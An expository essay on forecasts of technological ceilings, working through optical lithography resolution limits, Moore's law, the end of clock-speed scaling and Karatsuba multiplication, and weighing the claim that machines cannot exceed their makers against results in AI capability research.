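# Forecasts of technological ceilings and the claim that machines cannot exceed their makers

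## What a ceiling forecast and the maker argument claim

A ceiling forecast is a claim that a stated measure of a technology's performance will not pass a stated level. People have made such forecasts about sailing ships, piston engines, computer chips and artificial intelligence. The maker argument is that a machine cannot be more capable than whoever made it. This is also a ceiling forecast, with the maker's ability as the level, but it rests on an intuition about where abilities come from, while ceiling forecasts usually rest on a calculation or a graph.

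### The four parts of a ceiling forecast

A complete ceiling forecast names a measurable quantity, a level it will not pass, a binding constraint (the one factor the forecaster expects to stop further progress), and the assumptions the forecaster holds fixed when working out the level. Suppose an engineer predicts that bicycle couriers will never average more than 30 kilometers an hour across a working day. The quantity is average speed, the level is 30 kilometers an hour, and the binding constraint is the power a rider's legs can sustain. One assumption is that nobody fits a motor. If somebody does, the forecast will fail even if the engineer is right about riders' legs.

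The assumptions are the easiest part of a ceiling forecast to leave out, because people in a trade often don't recognize what they all take for granted as an assumption. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found this among the makers of chip-printing equipment, whose 1977 forecast for optical lithography took lens size as given. Henderson argues that people in a mature industry come to mistake current performance for an absolute limit.

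Economists have measured how much wrong assumptions contribute to errors in their forecasts. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) compared yearly forecasts of German GDP with the assumptions behind them, and found that over 75% of the squared forecast error moved together with the squared error in the assumptions. Correct assumptions would have cut the typical error from 1.52% to 1.13%. *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* (Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult, 2025) concluded that the standard regression method understates the effect, especially for assumptions about world trade. These percentages do not carry over to technology, but ceiling forecasts often extend decades ahead, which gives their assumptions far more time to go wrong.

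### Physical limits, engineering limits and slowing trends

A physical limit follows from laws of nature and holds for any design. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, gives the example of Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An engineering limit holds only for a given design, material or practice. For example, however much shipwrights refine a sailing ship, its speed is limited by how efficiently sails turn wind into motion, but that limit doesn't apply to a steamship. Other ceilings are based only on a record of slowing improvement, with no mechanism to explain them. Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues (2008), in *The Citius End*, inferred from the history of Olympic world records that most of them were nearly final.

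People often call engineering limits "physical" or "natural", and these limits usually do involve a law of nature. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the speed of sound among the physical limits that "broad technical choices" determine. The speed of sound is a property of air, but it obstructs only some aircraft. A practical test is whether a different design would escape the limit. If so, it is an engineering limit, however much physics went into calculating it.

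For the sports forecast, Berthelot and colleagues took 3,263 world records from 1896 to 2007 and fitted each event with exponential curves that flatten toward a final value. By their estimate, the records stood at 75% of their final values in 1896 and at 99% in 2007. Half of the 125 events they used for prediction would come within 0.05% of the final value by 2027, "present conditions prevailing", though the uncertainty around that date ran from 2002 to 2120. The paper describes the ceiling as physiological, but the calculation uses no facts about muscles or lungs. Since every curve of this family flattens out, the fit could show where a ceiling lay but not whether there was one. A straight line gives an absurd answer instead. *Has Athletic Performance Reached its Peak?* recounts one for the 100 meters that eventually predicts a race taking no time at all. The choice of curve therefore determines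 much of the forecast before any data are fitted. The same caution applies to the S-curve, a popular picture of technical progress as slow, then fast, then slow again, which the MIT notes call "not a magic forecasting tool".

### Loose and tight limits

A limit can be true and still be almost useless to a forecaster. A loose limit lies far above what anyone has achieved or could achieve, while a tight one lies close to it. If the limit is a minimum, such as Landauer's, a loose one lies far below instead. For example, a chip with a billion logic gates that draws 100 watts and runs at three billion cycles per second uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per gate per cycle. That is roughly ten thousand times Landauer's minimum for one bit, so the minimum will not constrain the chip's designers for some time.

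Estimates of how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a chip) can last differ because they consider different limits. Markov cites two calculations from basic physics, by Lloyd and by Krauss, that give it another 150 and 600 years, but he dismisses both limits as too loose to constrain practical computers. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap, which considered manufacturing and cost, gave it 10 to 20 years at the time.

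Markov found that reasonably tight limits are rare. One of the few concerns parallel computing. Signals travel at a finite speed, so in *t* steps a signal can reach at most about *t*³ processors in three-dimensional space. Each processor can do at most *t* steps of work in that time, for a total of at most about *t*⁴. A job that needs *T* steps on a single processor therefore needs at least about the fourth root of *T* steps, however many processors share it. Ignoring constant factors, a job of a trillion steps would need at least about a thousand. This limit holds for every design that obeys the speed of light, and it matters at scales that engineers care about.

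Most limits are less useful. Energy limits derived from first principles are very loose, and engineers can often get round the limits on deployed technology. A forecaster will therefore seldom find a ceiling that is both certain and near. Markov advises engineers who run into a limit to study its assumptions, because they can usually find a way round it there.

### What "maker" and "exceed" can mean

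People usually believe the maker argument because they think everything in a machine came from the people who built it. At the start of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a common belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless somebody put it in, and rejected it entirely. A milder version is current among researchers. In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) writes that human creators still limit what language models can do, because the models learn inefficiently from small bodies of text, depend on a finite stock of human writing, and train by methods that human researchers have to discover.

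Whether any version is true depends on what its key words mean, and "maker" is ambiguous. It can mean one programmer, a company's whole staff, or, for a language model trained on the writing of millions of people, something close to humanity. These set very different standards, since a machine can outperform good students and still fall far short of the best specialists. Yang had language models search for better ways to train other, smaller models. On one task, their best method reached 69.4% on a mathematics test, while the best student in a Stanford graduate class with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. On another, their best method needed 19.7 minutes to hit a target that the leading human entry on a public leaderboard hit in under 2.1.

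*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. As an example of such a group, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper's "human-level" system only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks.

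The number of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. A widely used scale by Morris and colleagues grades a system by the share of people it outperforms: more than half for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso", and everyone for "superhuman". It grades breadth separately. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) points out that the Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go on this scale but not even competent at anything else. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale treats breadth as either narrow or general, and they propose five degrees of it. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives a stricter definition, under which the machine must beat a human player in at least one game, lose to that player in none, and never play in a way that experts judge below average. The definition relies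 on experts because "better" has no obvious meaning in games where one side's gain is not the other's loss, as is the case in much of ordinary life.

Wiener observed that a machine can surpass people at a task through speed and precision without surpassing their intelligence. Yang applies the same distinction to the dissertation's results, granting that they came from quantity making up for inferior quality, and asks whether a creation can truly surpass its creator rather than "out-grind" them. But a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any program's steps by hand, so given unlimited time, every advantage of a machine is an advantage of speed. The distinction is therefore useful only with a time limit, such as whether the person would reach the same answer in a week or in a career.

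A pocket calculator does long division faster than its designer and without slips, so the crudest reading of the maker argument, "no machine can exceed its maker at anything", is false. Nobody finds the calculator's advantage troubling, because the designer knows the method it uses.

A chess program is a stronger counterexample than a calculator, since its designer may not know the best move. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) already allowed that a machine might well defeat the person who programmed it, and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote a paper on the possibility two years later. Machines have long since done so, and a table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero above 100% of humans. So the argument fails at one task even if the maker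 is taken to be all of humanity. Its defender can still reply that a chess program wins by examining more positions than any person could, which is the same kind of advantage a calculator has.

It remains open to dispute whether machines can meet three conditions together: exceed all of humanity, do so at most tasks, and do so by better judgment. The 2024 table marked general superhuman ability as "not yet achieved". AI has since succeeded at single tasks much harder than board games. For example, Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. But these single results do not yet cover most tasks.

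### The maker argument as a ceiling forecast

The maker argument has four parts. The quantity is capability, the level is the maker's own, and the binding constraint is that the machine has only what the maker gave it. The assumption held fixed, which is seldom stated, is that the maker is the machine's only source, so the machine learns nothing from experiments, opponents or the results of its own attempts.

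Capability, unlike speed, is not a single quantity. Theorists have proposed a single score for it, the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. But nobody can compute it exactly, and the human level has no special place on its scale. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think it unlikely that artificial intelligence would level off near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of systems, because processing speed, working memory and the number of copies all grow with computing power. These are mostly advantages of quantity, so they count for more against the reading about speed than against the one about judgment. Genewein and colleagues still expect a ceiling, set by diminishing returns or hard limits on computing, which shows that a person can reject the maker argument and believe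 in a ceiling.

In the form that Wiener attacked, the maker argument is meant to apply to any machine, as a physical limit would. Yang's three caps are instead engineering limits. They describe how people currently build language models, and Yang tries to loosen them in the dissertation.

The simplest evidence against a ceiling forecast is a measurement beyond the stated level. If the forecast's assumptions still held when the technology passed that level, the calculation was wrong. If one of them had failed, the calculation may still be right, but anyone who relied on the prediction was misled. The measurement must also be of the quantity that was forecast. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* reports that Sabastian Sawe ran the London Marathon in 1:59:30 on 26 April 2026, and World Athletics' *Ratified* counts seven senior world records in the first five months of that year. Neither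 fact refutes a forecast about half of 125 events, but it would be refuted by a count after 2027 that found most of those records still improving by more than 0.05%.

When a technology stops improving at its predicted ceiling, this is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems. Henderson cites Clayton Christensen's work on disk drives, where firms that expected a component to reach its limit moved their money to competing technologies and so helped the prediction come true.

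One machine that beats its maker at one task refutes the version of the maker argument that says machines cannot exceed their makers at any task. Testing the broader versions requires a comparison that fixes in advance the people, the range of tasks, and the time and tools each side may use. To refute the version about judgment, the machine would have to stay ahead even when the people are given much more time. Tools need particular care because human performance improves as people get better ones. Genewein and colleagues note that people could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work, and they rule this out as against the spirit of the comparison. Allowing it, and crediting the maker with whatever the machine achieves, would make the maker argument true by definition, so that no observation could count against it and it would no longer be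 a forecast.

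## How a limit was calculated and passed: optical lithography

Optical lithography uses light to print circuits on silicon. From 1977, industry experts confidently predicted its limit using two short formulas and a handful of numbers. Few ceiling forecasts come with a calculation that an outsider can redo, but this one does. Changing the numbers one at a time shows which assumptions failed and how much each one mattered.

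### How light prints a circuit

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The manufacturer coats the wafer with resist, a chemical that reacts to light, and shines light onto it through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light changes the resist wherever it lands, so the manufacturer can strip those parts away, work on the silicon underneath, remove the remaining resist and start on the next layer. In the early 1990s a chip could need twenty of these rounds, each lined up precisely with the one before. The machine that positions the mask and projects its image is called an aligner.

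Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, so chipmakers judge an aligner mainly by the smallest feature it can print. In the late 1960s an aligner cost a few thousand dollars and printed features 10 to 15 micrometers wide (a micrometer is a thousandth of a millimeter). By 1994 one cost two to three million dollars and printed features well under one micrometer.

Henderson collected the research costs and sales of every aligner project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people in 1987 and 1988, including senior design engineers, marketing executives and university scientists. Henderson then wrote a history of the industry and asked people who knew it well to correct it. The interviews took place after the first forecasts had failed, so hindsight may have affected what people remembered of their earlier assumptions. But the forecasts themselves were on record, and Henderson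 plotted the predicted limits against the performance that aligners reached. The predicted limit kept falling as the machines improved, from about 1.4 micrometers in the late 1970s to about 0.2 in 1994.

### The forecast of 1977

The smallest feature an aligner can focus follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution here is a width, so smaller is better. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, including the chemistry of the resist, and the experts of 1977 took it to be about 1.0.

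An aligner can therefore print finer features if its makers shorten the wavelength, enlarge the aperture or lower *k*₁. The experts ruled out a larger aperture because of what it does to the depth of focus, the distance above and below the wafer's surface within which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = *k*₂ × wavelength / numerical aperture²

Here *k*₂ is 0.5. Doubling the aperture halves the width of the smallest feature, but it cuts the depth of focus to a quarter, and a wafer is never perfectly flat. Chipmakers at the time wanted a depth of focus three times the resolution. The largest aperture that satisfies them is the one at which the two sides of this equation match:

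0.5 × wavelength / numerical aperture² = 3 × 1.0 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The wavelength cancels out, leaving a numerical aperture of 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167. (A footnote in Henderson's paper gives the result as 0.170, apparently a rounding error.) The leading aligners of the day also focused light with mirrors, and engineers found it very hard to raise the numerical aperture of those systems above 0.167. This agreement between the rule and the hardware probably made the number seem more reliable than it was.

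The wavelength was the only remaining variable. Aligners in the late 1970s used light of 436 nanometers (0.436 micrometers), known as the g-line, which gives a limit of 0.436 / 0.167 = 2.61 micrometers. The experts doubted that anyone could go much below 240 nanometers, so the final limit was 0.240 / 0.167 = 1.44 micrometers. They expected X-rays or electron beams, which have far shorter wavelengths, to replace light within a decade or so.

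Henderson calls the 240-nanometer light the "i-line", but the i-line is at 365 nanometers (Adner and Kapoor, 2016, *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*; van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, *The High NA EUV exposure tool*). At that wavelength, the limit would have been 2.19 micrometers. So either Henderson misnamed the light, or the limit of 1.44 micrometers is too low. The forecast fails in both cases, and it would have failed sooner with a limit of 2.19 micrometers.

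### How the assumptions gave way

The lenses changed first. In 1978 manufacturers introduced aligners that used glass lenses instead of mirrors, and by 1980 it was clear that chipmakers would accept them. Nikon and Canon, two Japanese companies with long experience in optics, then entered the industry and made a series of advances in lens design, which the experts had considered a mature field. Meanwhile chipmakers learned to work with a shallower depth of focus, until leading factories needed a depth only about equal to the resolution. Better resists and tighter process control brought *k*₁ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in research.

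Putting Henderson's values into the resolution formula, one change after another, gives these limits in micrometers:

| Change | *k*₁ | Numerical aperture | Limit at 436 nm | Limit at 365 nm | Limit at 240 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of 1977 | 1.0 | 0.167 | 2.61 | 2.19 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 1.0 | 0.43 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Depth of focus equal to resolution | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
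| Better resists and control, in production | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| The same, in research settings | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

At any fixed wavelength, the larger aperture reduces the limit by a factor of three and the lower *k*₁ by a factor of two, for a sixfold reduction overall. The experts had treated wavelength as the main constraint, but even with the old 436-nanometer light the limit is now 0.44 micrometers, less than a third of the limit they had set for much shorter wavelengths.

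The larger lenses would have been of little use unless chipmakers also accepted a shallower depth of focus. At an aperture of 0.43 and a *k*₁ of 1.0, the depth of focus is only about 1.2 times the resolution, so a chipmaker who insisted on three times the resolution could not have used them. At a wavelength of 240 nanometers, moving from the first row of the table to the third reduces the depth of focus from 4.3 micrometers to 0.48. Even an expert who knew everything about lenses would still have had to foresee that factories could work with such a shallow depth of focus.

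The rival technologies also had problems. The first X-ray aligners were designed to print features of 1 to 1.5 micrometers, only slightly smaller than the forecast limit for light. By 1994 they had to print features of about 0.1 micrometers. Their masks were fragile and had to be the same size as the finished pattern, whereas masks for light were typically five times larger and therefore easier to make. Adner and Kapoor, who studied ten generations of lithography equipment sold between 1972 and 2009, attributed the failure of X-rays largely to such problems, and not only to the progress of optical machines.

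In 1994, experts again predicted the end of optical lithography. They put its limit at around 0.20 micrometers, and at the pace of the time, the leading chipmakers would need a replacement within three or four years. But by 2001, according to Adner and Kapoor, machines using 248-nanometer light were printing features of 0.13 micrometers. The industry's planners had also underestimated these machines. Their 1991 roadmap put the limit at 0.25 micrometers, and later editions lowered it to 0.15 in 1997 and 0.13 in 1999.

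### The 2001 roadmap and the lens in water

The 2001 edition of the roadmap, by then international, again forecast that optical lithography would soon reach its limit. In *The end of optical on the ITRS lithography roadmap*, Levinson (2002), who chaired the roadmap's American lithography group, wrote that the industry was clearly approaching the physical limits of optical lithography. Chipmakers would need a different technology for the 45-nanometer node "without some invention" that significantly changed the practice. A node is a generation of chips, which the roadmap named after its half-pitch, or half the distance from one printed line to the next. The candidates were electron projection and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

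Chipmakers reached 45 nanometers with ordinary ultraviolet light, and did so "without fanfare", according to Rothschild's *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography* (2010). Over twenty years, the wavelength had fallen from 365 to 193 nanometers, the numerical aperture had risen from 0.5 to 1.35, and *k*₁ had dropped from 0.7 to 0.27. In the formula, the old values give a limit of 511 nanometers and the new ones give 39. The shorter wavelength again contributed least to this thirteenfold gain, a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.7 from the aperture and 2.6 from *k*₁.

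A numerical aperture of 1.35 would be impossible in air, because the numerical aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer, and the index of air is about 1. This is a real physical limit, and engineers got round it by filling the gap with water, whose index at 193 nanometers is 1.44. They had considered this method, called immersion, impractical until a few years before they adopted it. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, developed it in 2003.

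Levinson's sentence was correct as written, because immersion was an invention that changed the practice. But a forecast with such an exception helps planners little unless it includes an estimate of how likely the invention is. Levinson expected the next step to be 157-nanometer light, which the industry pursued from about 1997 to 2003 and then abandoned because of problems with materials and the economics of growing lens crystals. Immersion also had a ceiling. Researchers tried transparent liquids other than water, but the best had a refractive index of about 1.65, too small a gain to justify the investment. ASML still gives 1.35 as the highest numerical aperture of its machines that use ordinary ultraviolet light.

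### Printing a pattern in several passes

By 2010, *k*₁ was close to its physical limit, which ASML gives as 0.25. No design can go below this in a single exposure, because light spreads out as it passes through the mask and lens, and the finest repeating patterns blur away. For 193-nanometer light and an aperture of 1.35, the smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometers.

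The floor applies only to a pattern printed in one step. A chipmaker can print every second line, then shift the mask and print the lines in between. A chipmaker can also print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each one. Rothschild reported patterns made in this way with an effective *k*₁ of 0.15. The limit still applies to each exposure, but the finished pattern is finer than a single exposure could produce.

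Rothschild expected double patterning to take optical lithography to a half-pitch of 23 nanometers, and warned against assuming that more passes would take it further. Alignment errors accumulate with each pass, and each pass adds time and expense. Chipmakers did go further. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that repeated exposures at 193 nanometers can make chips of the "7-nanometer" and even "5-nanometer" generations, though these names no longer describe a half-pitch. According to Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, the finest metal lines in the 7-nanometer generation repeat roughly every 40 nanometers, which is a half-pitch of about 20. Rothschild's figure was therefore close for that generation.

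Single features can be narrower than the half-pitch. Flagello, who worked for Nikon's research company, wrote in *Forecasting Optical Lithography* that factories were using 193-nanometer light to print features about 10 nanometers wide, a twentieth of the light's wavelength, and added, "Nobody predicted this". Scoring a forecast in this field therefore requires first checking whether it concerned a line's width, the half-pitch or only the name of a generation.

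### Extreme ultraviolet light: a limit passed or a technology replaced?

Leading chipmakers finally switched to EUV because of the cost of all these passes. Tom's Hardware reports that a 7-nanometer chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with 193-nanometer light, but nine with EUV. *Limits of Lithography* (2001) argued that optical lithography had survived so long because improving it had always been cheaper than replacing it, and suggested that this might one day change. This forecast held up better than the calculated limits did, although it gave neither a level nor a date.

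EUV machines follow the same resolution formula. With an aperture of 0.33, they print a half-pitch of about 13 nanometers in one exposure. A newer type, called High NA, has an aperture of 0.55, which reduces the half-pitch to about 8 nanometers if *k*₁ stays the same. With *k*₁ at its floor of 0.25, the half-pitch would be about 6 nanometers.

High NA machines were first used in commercial production in 2026. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using them for some layers of some laptop processors. Intel had also qualified those layers on older EUV machines, so the processors did not depend on the new ones. In September, ASML (2026) reported that High NA machines had processed more than a million wafers, including those used for testing and research. Huang (2026), in *High NA EUV chips near production,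 but economics will be the pacemaker*, counted ten systems in operation at four customers, with three more on the way.

Cost again limits how fast the industry adopts High NA EUV machines. Cutress puts the price of one at close to $380 million, two to three times that of an older EUV machine. LaPedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, puts it at $400 million. The new optics also halve the area one exposure can cover, from 858 to 429 square millimeters, so the largest chips need two exposures stitched together. Cutress cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that one High NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an older one. At that ratio, a High NA exposure saves money if it replaces three older exposures, but not if it replaces two. SemiAnalysis expected High NA to become cheaper for most layers around 2030. The Taiwanese chipmaker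 TSMC has bought machines for testing but has no plans to use them in production soon.

Whether EUV passed the old limit or replaced the technology depends on what "optical" covers. EUV is light, it exposes resist using a mask, and van Schoot and colleagues, from ASML and the lens maker Zeiss, present it as the latest step in 35 years of improvement that include the g-line. But it needs mirrors instead of lenses, as well as new light sources and masks, and Levinson and Rothschild both classed it as a rival to optical lithography.

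A forecast should be judged by what the forecasters meant by their words. The roadmap's planners named EUV as a successor to optical lithography, so its achievements are not evidence that optical lithography passed its limit. But chipmakers passed the limit without EUV, using 193-nanometer light to print a half-pitch of 45 nanometers, 32 times finer than the 1.44 micrometers originally forecast. The forecast also fails under a narrower definition of the technology. Henderson reports that larger lenses took even the g-line to around 0.9 micrometers, when its predicted limit had been 2.6. The experts were right that something with a much shorter wavelength would eventually take over, but they were wrong about the limit by a wide margin and about the date by decades.

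### Why the forecasts looked scientific

The forecasters had a respectable theory to support them. In a 1986 book, the management consultant Richard Foster used the S-curve to describe how one technology displaces another. As a technology nears its limit, each further gain takes more effort, and a new technology takes over when its curve crosses the old one's. Foster held that physics and the basic design together set the limit, so a firm could calculate it in advance and switch in time. The innovation researcher Devendra Sahal gave a different reason to expect a ceiling. Sahal argued in 1985 that engineers improve a design by changing its scale or adding complexity, and that it eventually becomes too large, too small or too complicated to develop further.

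When Henderson plotted feature size against cumulative years of research work, lithography seemed to fit the expected curve, with rapid progress after a standard design appeared in 1966 and slower, more expensive gains later. *On the dynamics of forecasting in technologically complex environments* (Henderson, 1997) accepts the curve as a description of the past but warns against using it uncritically to forecast. A slowdown shows that the present approach is yielding less, but not what lens makers, resist chemists or factory engineers will do next. The Rayleigh criterion was correct throughout, but the experts mistakenly treated the values they put into it as equally fixed.

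The mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. Henderson points out that if X-ray machines had arrived on schedule, analysts could have later explained the end of optical lithography as a plain consequence of the Rayleigh criterion.

A forecast can also help bring about its own success, as it did at the disk-drive firms Christensen studied. He found that S-curves gave these firms little guidance about how much their components could improve. Individual components often improved dramatically and unexpectedly, and he concluded that the technology was too complex to forecast accurately. Henderson thinks the same self-fulfilling effect could occur wherever investment follows assumptions about a limit.

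In lithography, belief in the limit also diverted a lot of money, including more than a billion dollars that IBM spent on X-rays. Such a prediction is most likely to fulfill itself when everyone who could disprove it believes it, but here other firms kept improving optical machines. Adner and Kapoor report that Nikon began selling i-line machines in 1985, while Canon fitted larger lenses to g-line machines. The g-line kept improving for six more years, and the i-line took seven years to overtake it in the market.

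The industry's roadmaps had the opposite effect on the 248-nanometer machines. When their successors ran into trouble with resists, the planners lowered their estimate of the smallest feature the old machines could print to 0.13 micrometers, which signaled to the whole industry that it should spend more on improving them. The machines then reached that size on time. The revised forecast was partly a plan, so its accuracy is weak evidence that anyone could foresee a limit. Money spent on a successor can also help the old technology, as when research on lens materials for 157-nanometer light produced better lenses for 193-nanometer light.

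This makes it hard to measure how much room a technology had left. Adner and Kapoor acknowledge that they could observe only the improvements firms made, not those that were possible. They think the difference is small in lithography, because their interviewees agreed on which bottlenecks held each generation back and some customers always wanted better versions of the old machines. We cannot assume the same of a technology that everyone has abandoned. Once chipmakers had moved to immersion, they had little reason to solve the remaining problems of 157-nanometer light, so its failure does not show how far it could have gone.

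## Limits forecast for chips and algorithms

Finer printing lets chipmakers fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, into the same area. People have forecast how many transistors a chip can hold, how fast its clock can run, and how few steps a program needs for a given task. They often underestimated the number of transistors and greatly overestimated clock speed. The limits on programs were mostly conjectures, and in October and November 2026 AI systems refuted several that experts had believed for decades and proved others.

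### When Moore's law was supposed to end

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. According to McKenzie (2023), Moore called the original prediction a "wild extrapolation". He also expected the cost per transistor to fall almost in proportion as the number on a chip rose. A forecast that Moore's law will end may therefore mean that density will stop rising, that doubling will take longer than two years, or that transistors will stop getting cheaper.

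Robert Colwell, a former Intel engineer who directed chip research at the American defense research agency DARPA, gave one of the more precise dates for the end of Moore's law. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reports that Colwell named 2020 as the earliest year, would accept 2022, and expected the end to come at the 7- or 5-nanometer generation.

Colwell's date was wrong for density, which kept rising. Intel fit over 100 million transistors into a square millimeter by 2019, and IBM had fit 333 million into the same area by 2023. TSMC planned to open a factory for 2-nanometer chips in 2025, and Intel began using High NA lithography machines in 2026.

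The forecast is more accurate as a prediction about pace, which is how Merritt's article defines Moore's law. Doubling every two years from Intel's 2019 figure would have given 800 million transistors per square millimeter in 2025. If TSMC's 2-nanometer chips are about as dense as IBM's, the doubling time over those six years was closer to three and a half years.

Cost is harder to judge. McKenzie puts the price of TSMC's 2-nanometer factory at $33 billion, against $15–20 billion for a 5-nanometer one. A factory that costs twice as much must produce twice as many transistors to keep its cost per transistor level, so its price alone does not show whether transistors have stopped getting cheaper. McKenzie expects economics to decide how far Moore's law can go. In 2014, Markov cited the industry roadmap's forecast of 10 to 20 more years, which also reflected costs. That forecast does not run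 out until 2034.

Moore was more cautious about dates. In an interview for the law's 50th anniversary, he said he could never see more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding". But he saw no way around two limits, the speed of light and the size of atoms, and thought the industry would be up against them within a couple of generations.

Some parts of a transistor are much closer to the atomic limit than others. Ten silicon atoms are about 2 nanometers wide, but McKenzie puts the distance from one transistor's gate to the next in a "2-nanometer" chip at about 50 nanometers, or some 250 atoms, which leaves room for further shrinking. The insulating layer inside the transistor had much less room. Markov reports that it was only half a nanometer thick in the 22-nanometer generation, so current leaked through it and a few missing atoms could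 change how the transistor behaved. This limit applied to the thickness of one layer in one design, and engineers got around it by redesigning the transistor as an upright fin with a thicker insulator wrapped around it.

Markov describes how chipmakers also worked around a limit on wiring. In 1995 an Intel researcher argued that the wires between transistors were the real limit on fast chips, because thin wires resist current and thick ones take up space. Chipmakers responded by stacking wires of different sizes, with thin ones for short connections and thick ones for long ones. A typical chip went from four layers of equally spaced wires in 2000 to as many as 16 layers, with spacings that differed by a factor of 32. This eased the problem but didn't remove it, and by 2014 between 50% and 80% of the logic gates in fast chips only boosted signals along the wires.

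### Why clocks stopped getting faster

A processor's clock times its work, ticking three billion times a second at 3 gigahertz (GHz). The industry roadmap at first predicted 10 GHz processors for the 45-nanometer generation, but the ones chipmakers built ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

The planners had a reason for their optimism. Under Dennard scaling, a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, smaller transistors can switch faster without making the chip any hotter. The power that a transistor uses when it switches follows this relation:

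power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

Capacitance is the amount of charge the transistor holds per volt. Suppose engineers halve both the voltage and every length in the transistor. The capacitance halves, the square of the voltage falls to a quarter, and the clock can run twice as fast. Each transistor then uses ½ × ¼ × 2 = ¼ of the power. It also occupies a quarter of the area, so the power per square millimeter stays the same.

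The rule works only while the voltage keeps falling. A transistor needs enough voltage to switch reliably and quickly, with a safety margin, and by the early 2000s engineers could not lower it much further. If a transistor's dimensions are halved and its clock speed is doubled at constant voltage, it uses the same power in a quarter of the area, so the chip produces four times as much heat per square millimeter. Even at the same clock speed, the heat per square millimeter doubles. In 2004 Intel canceled a 4 GHz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Other companies kept their clock speeds between 1 and 6 GHz.

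Chipmakers got more performance by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores at half the speed and 70% of the voltage can do the work of one fast core with about half the power (2 × ½ × 0.7² = 0.49) if the work divides evenly, which it often does not. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job does little for the rest. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, adding cores cannot make the whole job more than ten times faster.

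Researchers also forecast a ceiling for multicore chips, calculating that heat would soon force them to keep 99% of their circuits switched off at any moment. Executives at Microsoft and IBM announced the end of the multicore era. But parallel computing continued to spread. By 2023, according to McKenzie, designers were turning to graphics processors for artificial intelligence because these processors calculate in parallel more effectively.

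The heat problem is an engineering limit, since other devices could avoid it. Markov mentions quantum dots, tiny structures that can switch at a thousand gigahertz or more but are poor at sending signals over a distance. An engineering limit can last a long time if every known alternative is worse in some other way.

Markov attributes the roadmap's mistake to overlooking important limits and assuming solutions long before anyone had developed and tested them. He also cites a 2004 quantum computing roadmap that forecast 50 qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) by 2012. The lithographers had made the opposite mistake by assuming that lenses and factories would not change.

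### Multiplication and the n² conjecture

Better hardware makes each step of a program faster, but the number of steps depends on the algorithm. Computer scientists describe how this number grows with the size of the problem, *n*, ignoring constant factors. If an algorithm takes about *n*² steps, doubling *n* quadruples the work on any machine. Markov notes that limits on this growth still hold after many improvements in hardware, though most of these limits are unproven.

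The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Murtagh (2026), in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, writes that mathematicians believed for millennia that no method was faster. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov stated this belief as a conjecture, which Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, refuted in 1960.

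Karatsuba's method replaces four multiplications with three. To multiply 12 by 34, the school method uses 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method uses 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two results from the third leaves 10, which is the sum of 1 × 4 and 2 × 3. The answer is 3 × 100 + 10 × 10 + 8 = 408.

For longer numbers, the method splits each number into halves, the halves into quarters, and so on. Doubling the length then triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the number of steps for *n*-digit numbers grows as *n*^1.585. For 1,000-digit numbers, that is about 57,000 steps instead of 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

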